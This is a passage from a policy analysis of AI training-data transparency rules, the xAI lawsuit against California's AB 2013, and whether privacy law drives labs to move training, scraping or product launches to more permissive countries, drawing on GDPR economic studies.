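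Labs' documents mostly follow the structure of each local law and give the least detail the labs think they can defend. OpenAI's EU and Californian summaries use different formats, cover different models and give different dates, but their statements about filtering personal data are nearly the same. This suggests that OpenAI uses one filtering process for both, so the summaries offer no evidence that labs treat Europeans' public data differently from Californians'.

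European law still benefits readers elsewhere, because anyone can open the EU summaries. A developer in Bengaluru can use one to check whether GPT-6 Astra's training data includes Common Crawl. Indian law does not require such summaries, so a lab that trains a model only for the Indian market need not publish one.

Pleias and Apertus scored well mainly because they already document their data openly. A developer that releases its corpus, or the code to rebuild it, reveals little more by publishing a summary. Their results show that teams with far fewer staff than OpenAI can use the template, though disclosure could still disadvantage a company whose rivals would study the list.

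The AI Office is investigating whether providers' summaries comply, according to the AI Accountability Lab. If it decides that listing types of website is not enough, that would be the clearest test of whether labs will name domains to avoid a fine.

### xAI's lawsuit and the trade-secret objection

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013's first deadline. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI wrote in its complaint that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

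The property argument has some legal basis, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution's takings clause. A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because the company has kept it secret. The research institute LawAI points out that AB 2013 makes no exception for trade secrets. xAI argues that even a partial account of sources could reveal to rivals which data to collect.

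Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block enforcement while the case continued. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026) and had not specifically identified its secrets (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). On free speech, he treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. He wrote that the claim that the information has no value for consumers "strains credulity" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

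Bernal based this ruling on the early evidence and also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so AB 2013 remained in force. If xAI wins, the EU's duties will not change, but labs will have one less reason to publish anything for American readers.

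California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI cannot identify a secret it would have to reveal. xAI's disclosure supports the state's position, since it names only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, and the state has not publicly acted against the company. If that disclosure complies, companies have to reveal very little under the law. If the law requires more detail, xAI's fear of having to reveal secrets is more realistic, but so is its complaint that the law is vague.

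*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data it took from other people. This is a good moral point, but it is legally incomplete because a company can have a trade secret in a collection of public facts if the selection is valuable and not generally known. For example, a customer list can be a trade secret even if every name on it appears in a phone book.

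The stronger reply is that labs can keep their selection of data confidential while disclosing the facts that matter to the people described in it. Rivals could learn something from a ranked list of domains or the proportions of a training mix, but little from an admission that the corpus contains health data or from the recall of the filter that looks for it. The Commission's template already draws part of this distinction by letting labs keep the exact mix and the details of licensed data confidential.

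A lab could offer a search tool that lets people check whether it crawled a particular domain, one domain at a time. Competitors could query the tool in bulk, so the lab would need to limit requests. Site owners can often see a lab's crawler in their server logs, so the crawl is less secret than labs suggest. The neighbour cannot see the forum's logs and would gain the most from such a tool, although she would still have to know which forum to enter.

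## Whether training moves to permissive countries

AI developers could practice jurisdictional arbitrage, placing an activity in a country because its rules are looser. Business groups often warn that strict privacy laws cause this. But a lab that trains in Texas for the cheap electricity is not doing so to avoid European law, even if being outside Europe happens to help it legally.

A lab that trains on public personal data could move its computing or its scraping to a more permissive country, or keep its products out of strict countries. Each choice would leave different evidence.

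| What changes | What arbitrage predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing happens | Training grows in countries with loose privacy rules by more than their chips, power and capital explain | Countries with loose rules but little capital attract little training |
| Where the scraping happens | Labs run crawlers or hire scraping firms in loose countries, then import the corpus | Labs crawl from where they already operate, and importing a corpus brings the same duties |
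| Where the product is on sale | Products reach strict countries late or never, and privacy law is the reason | Delays follow other laws, or differ between countries with the same privacy law |

### Moving the computing

The most direct statement of the idea from a large developer came from Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta, at a conference in India on 12 April 2025. He said some people believed that India could become "perhaps the most friendly jurisdiction on the whole planet" for data centres and model training, as Pandey (2025) reports in *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data*. He presented this as a hope that depended on India amending its data protection Act and on its Copyright Act permitting the copying that training involves.

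The amendment would let a company test whether public data "has been made legally available" instead of whether the person it describes published it. The Act now covers a stranger's forum post about a neighbour's epilepsy, because the neighbour did not publish it. Under Abraham's test, a lab could argue that the post was legally available unless a law forbade the stranger to write it.

The remark shows that Meta wanted such a change, but not that it or anyone else had moved training to India. That same week, Storyboard18's *Meta raises concerns over DPDP Act clauses* (2025) reported Meta's objections to other parts of the Act, including its limits on profiling minors, its parental consent rule and a possible requirement to keep data in India. With hundreds of millions of Indian users, Meta is subject to the restrictions in Indian law as well as the exemptions.

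Most AI computing is in the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% is spread across the rest of the world, including India, Europe and the Gulf. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

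The models are similarly distributed across countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the US in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. It assigns a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so the counts show where developers are based, not where they trained the models. Epoch AI's figures don't measure training alone, because they also include chips used to answer users' questions.

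Loose rules have not been enough to bring training to Japan. Japan is a better test of their effect than the US, which has loose privacy rules for public data but also the most chips and capital. A company in Japan can collect ordinary personal data without consent, and Japanese copyright law is among the most generous to AI developers. Yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Japan, like Germany and the UK, played only a marginal role, while the US had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%.

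Capital explains where training happens better than exemptions do. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, including $218 billion in California, and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI (The Next Web, 2026). Large data centres also need power, land and chips. The US has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the AI Index. Staff matter too, though less for the location of data centres than of research offices. In early 2026, Meta's policy chief Kevin Martin called India's AI talent unparalleled in an interview published as *Meta Flags DPDP Compliance Timeline Concerns* (Aryan, 2026).

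Companies move computing across borders when a rule blocks something they need. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Nobody appears to have documented a comparable effort to avoid a privacy law. The most likely reason is that a lab can already train on public pages in the US, so it would gain little by moving training to India or Singapore.

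This could change as data centres spread. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing by 2031, and countries outside the US, China and Europe about 11%, helped by very large sites planned in India, the Gulf and elsewhere. If India's share grows, that alone will be poor evidence that labs are avoiding stricter privacy laws, because cheap land, subsidies and a billion potential users would attract data centres under any privacy law. Stronger evidence would be labs training models in India for sale elsewhere while serving Indian users from other countries.

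### Moving the scraping

Scraping is much easier to move than training, since a crawler needs only servers and bandwidth. A lab could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, crawl from there and send the corpus home. It could also hire a contractor in Bengaluru, because India's data protection Act exempts Indian contractors from most duties when they process data about people outside India for a foreign client.

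Moving training to a permissive country would bring little legal gain. A lab with a European office or European users would still be the controller under the GDPR, wherever its contractor or crawler was. A subsidiary in Singapore would have to secure the data and answer access requests, while California's privacy law requires neither of an American lab holding public data about Californians.

Moving training to a permissive country helps only a company that stays out of the strict market entirely, and such a company does not need to move. Clearview AI, for example, was already operating in the US when it resisted European regulators.

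The leading labs' accounts, which describe one set of crawling rules for the whole web, also give no sign of relocation. This evidence is thin, since a lab could buy data from a scraping firm abroad without naming it. OpenAI publishes its crawler's IP addresses, so researchers could check roughly where the servers are, but not where its staff decided what to collect.

### Delaying or withholding release

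Delayed launches are the best-documented of the three. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023 after the regulator's order. That June, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard because the Irish regulator had received too little information about it. Bard launched there a month later. In 2024 Meta delayed the European launch of its AI assistant after pausing its plan to train on Europeans' posts. In each case, regulators raised privacy concerns directly before the delay.

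The UK is a useful comparison because its data protection law is nearly the same as the EU's. Google opened Bard to British and American users at the same time, in March 2023. Anthropic opened its Claude website in the UK and the US in July 2023, but not in the EU until May 2024. If the text of the GDPR had caused the EU delays, British users should have had to wait too. Enforcement is a better explanation, since a company that launches in the EU faces regulators in 27 countries, who may coordinate their action.

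Canadians waited longer than Europeans for both products, which is consistent with Canada's strict federal list of public sources. But ChatGPT stayed available in Canada while regulators investigated it, and Google was then in a separate dispute with the government over payments to news publishers. Other European delays had other causes. Apple, for example, blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms, when it held back its AI features in 2024.

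In July 2024, Meta gave a reason closer to privacy when it said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, and the dispute concerned training on Europeans' posts. Scraped web pages were evidently not what stopped the release, since Meta kept offering its text-only Llama models in the EU after training them on pages that inevitably describe many Europeans.

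Withholding a product also does little for the people whose pages were scraped. If a lab leaves France out of its launch, the model has still been trained on the page of a Lyon resident, and users in Texas can still ask about her. Delaying the French launch also leaves French data in the corpus, so it protects people only if the lab uses the time to add filters, as Meta did before it began training on European posts in 2025.

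### Copyright as a rival explanation

Even if legal rules did attract training to a country, privacy law might not be why. Copyright law gives a company a stronger reason to care where its computers are, because it generally depends on where the copying happens, while data protection laws mostly depend on where the company has offices and customers.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures. In 2025 Getty dropped the claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. If the complaint had been about the people in the photos, under European data protection law, training abroad would not have been a defence for a company serving Europeans.

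The EU has tried to stop providers from avoiding its copyright law by training elsewhere. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Its preamble states that this requirement applies wherever they train, although a preamble is not binding by itself.

The table compares the privacy and copyright rules that a commercial lab would face.

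| Place | Public personal data | Copying works for commercial training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Outside many state privacy laws | Fair use, which courts decide case by case |
| Japan | No consent needed for ordinary data | Allowed, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| Singapore | No consent needed, but other duties apply | Allowed if the lab has lawful access |
| India | Outside the Act if people published it themselves | No specific exception |
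| EU | No exemption | Allowed unless the owner opts out |
| UK | No exemption | Specific exception for non-commercial research only |

Japan and Singapore have permissive rules on both privacy and copyright, so if labs did move training there, the move would not show which law had attracted them. Comparing India and the EU is more informative, because India's privacy rule is looser than the EU's but its copyright rule is less certain. A lab that cared mainly about public personal data would prefer India, and one that cared mainly about copyright would prefer the EU, but so little training happens in either place that neither preference is visible.

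Abraham's hopes for India also depended on copyright. Section 52(1)(c) of India's Copyright Act permits "transient or incidental" storage that serves to provide links, access or integration, unless the owner has expressly prohibited it. Sneha Jain, a lawyer whom Pandey quotes, argued that storing works for training could qualify if the training itself did not infringe. A month earlier, Adarsh Ramanujan, a lawyer advising the Delhi High Court in a news agency's case against OpenAI, had told the court that Indian law has no exception for text and data mining, and that both collecting the data and training on it could infringe. Jain's reading is also strained, because a pretraining corpus that a lab keeps for years is hardly transient.

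Contrary to Meta's hopes, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025. Under it, developers could train on lawfully accessed works but would owe royalties to the owners.

Industry appeals to foreign rules often concern copyright as well. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that America would lose the AI race if Chinese developers had free access to data while American companies lost fair use. It was arguing for keeping American law as it was, and the argument did not concern personal data. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books was fair use, though one held that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not.

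### What economists have found about the GDPR

Complaints that privacy law in particular drives AI away predate ChatGPT. The Washington think tank ITIF (2019) predicted that the GDPR would put EU companies at a disadvantage to North American and Asian rivals in AI. Economists have since measured several negative effects of the law, but have not measured its effect on pretraining.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of companies' data use. It uses records from a large cloud-computing provider, covering 2015 to 2021, to compare EU companies with similar American companies in the same industries before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. This difference-in-differences design uses the change in the American group to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. Two years into the GDPR, EU companies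 stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison implied.

They estimated that the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive for the average company, and 28% in the software industry. Total production costs rose much less, by about 0.6% in software and 0.1% in manufacturing, because data is a small share of companies' costs. Even in processing information, data made up 23% of the cost and computing 77%. The cost of data rose less for large companies and for companies that use a lot of computing.

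A frontier lab is both, which suggests that the GDPR would make its data only slightly more expensive. But the study leaves out multinationals, which include most leading labs. It also ends before ChatGPT's release, and the companies in it were presumably storing their own business records, not copying the web. Its measure of cost would not capture a lab's biggest worry, that a regulator might order it to delete a model. A fall in European storage also does not show that the data went elsewhere, since companies may have kept less.

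Other studies find that the GDPR reduced investment:

- Jia, Jin and Wagman found that monthly venture deals for EU companies that rely more on data fell by about 31% relative to similar companies elsewhere, according to INFORMS, a professional association that publishes research.
- Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared industries that depend more and less on data, in Europe and the US, from 2014 to 2019. In the exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investor fell by 19.2% relative to the rest.

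Lower investment could matter more for AI than the cost of storage. If the GDPR discouraged American investors from backing European startups, some labs may never have started, and Europe would have less training even if no lab had left. This is the strongest argument that privacy law affects where training happens, but it concerns the whole GDPR, including its rules on consent, security and breaches. It does not show how much the lack of an exemption for public data contributes.

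Patent studies show a similar pattern. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) studied AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents on methods that need little data and fewer on methods that need a lot. Overall AI patenting in the EU fell, and established companies became more dominant. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) also found less AI patenting in countries under the GDPR than elsewhere, though it describes earlier research on privacy laws and innovation as mixed. *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, by the Bay Area Council, a California business group, puts the estimate from Yoon et al. at 10.8% fewer patents and uses it to argue against strict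 AI rules.

Patent counts are a rough guide to pretraining. A lab can build a corpus and train a leading model without patenting either, and an inventor can file fewer patents on data-intensive methods without moving to another country. The GDPR is also partly intended to encourage methods that need less personal data.

The pharmaceutical industry offers the closest parallel to moving data collection abroad. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) followed the drug and biotechnology companies among the world's top research spenders from 2013 to 2023, as the EU, South Korea and Japan introduced stricter privacy laws. Four years after a strict law took effect, the affected companies were spending about 39% less on research. The fall was larger for companies without foreign affiliates, which suggests that those with affiliates could shift work abroad, but the study does not observe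 relocation.

Europe's share of the world's commercial clinical trials also fell, from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, but companies were moving trials to cheaper countries with more patients anyway. A more basic difference is that a drug company has to recruit patients elsewhere to avoid European rules, whereas a lab in Texas can copy web pages about Europeans without moving.

*The GDPR effect*, by Frey and Presidente, directly supports the view that moving would not help. It measures exposure by how much of its output each industry in each country sold to the EU, not by where companies were based. Companies targeting EU markets lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average. A company in Singapore that sells to Germans bears these costs too, so a company could avoid them only by giving up its EU customers, not by relocating.

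### Whether governments loosen rules to compete

Even if no lab moves its training to a more permissive country, the threat of moving may persuade governments to relax their laws. Evidence of this would be governments that cite foreign competition and then weaken protection for public data.

In September 2024, companies including Meta, Spotify and Ericsson signed a public letter warning that Europe would fall further behind in AI without clearer decisions on using Europeans' data for training. Industry also funds some academic work. Google's Danish subsidiary sponsored a report by Pisani and Cennamo (2026) that treats EU data rules as a source of bottlenecks for AI, though they state that they worked independently.

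The EU has already relaxed one law, the AI Act. In November 2025, Popescu (2025), of the law firm Kinstellar, still described the Commission as promising "no stop the clock, no grace period, and no pause" for the Act, despite requests for delay from Google, Meta, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML. The Commission proposed a delay that same month. Parliament approved simpler rules in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the new deadlines became law in July, as KIberblick reports. The delays do not change the GDPR's rules on scraping.

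The GDPR amendments in the Digital Omnibus are still a proposal, and Parliament has yet to take a position. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission promoted the package as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029, so competitiveness is part of the motive. However, the Council's text would loosen the rules on sensitive data more than those on ordinary public pages.

noyb doubts that this would help Europe compete. It argues that most EU companies have neither the data nor the capital of their American rivals, so the main beneficiaries would be companies like Google and Meta. This is persuasive for data that a platform holds about its own users. It is weaker for scraped pages, because a startup in Tallinn can download Common Crawl's archive as easily as Google can. Demirer and colleagues' finding that data costs rose less for large companies also suggests that small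 ones have more to gain from simpler rules.

India fits the theory less well than Meta's remark implies. Parliament adopted the exclusion for public data in 2023, and Abraham could only guess that it was meant to allow model training. In August 2025 the industry body IAMAI asked for a temporary exemption for all AI training, which the government had not offered, and the government's rules that November did not include one. By March 2026 the government was proposing to cut the time companies had to comply with some provisions from 18 months to 12, as Aryan reports, and Meta was objecting. The government still has the power to exempt AI developers and could do so quickly if a large investment depended on it.

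Japan is a closer match because its regulator has proposed relaxing the consent rule on published sensitive data for some AI development. California, by contrast, has widened its right to deletion.

### Whether strict rules spread instead

The opposite theory, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", is that strict rules spread. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules worldwide because running one product is cheaper than running several. In its de jure form, other governments copy EU law.

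*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that the GDPR had a strong de facto effect. It also argues that data protection rules are more likely than other AI rules to lead companies to offer one version everywhere. If the law requires changes to training data, complying only for Europe means building a second dataset and possibly a second model, and pretraining is so expensive that few labs would do this.

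Companies that train on their own users' posts can easily treat countries differently, as Meta and LinkedIn have done. Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, told Mint that the company has an internal process for adapting its products to each country's law and was building a consent screen specifically for India (*Meta preps compliance with data law but flags child safety*).

Labs appear to build one corpus of scraped pages for use in every country. This is equally consistent with the Brussels effect and with an American standard applied worldwide. The large commercial labs have not reported screening web pages for health data or publishing searchable lists of domains, as European regulators advise, so there is little sign that they apply European privacy standards everywhere. The clearest European influence is on copyright, through the EU's code of practice.

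The Brussels effect on legislation is stronger. Demirer and colleagues note that 157 countries had data protection or privacy laws by early 2022, and many of the newer laws resemble the GDPR. The EU encourages this by letting data flow more easily to countries whose protection it considers adequate. But Brazil, China and India have copied the GDPR's structure without copying its treatment of public data.
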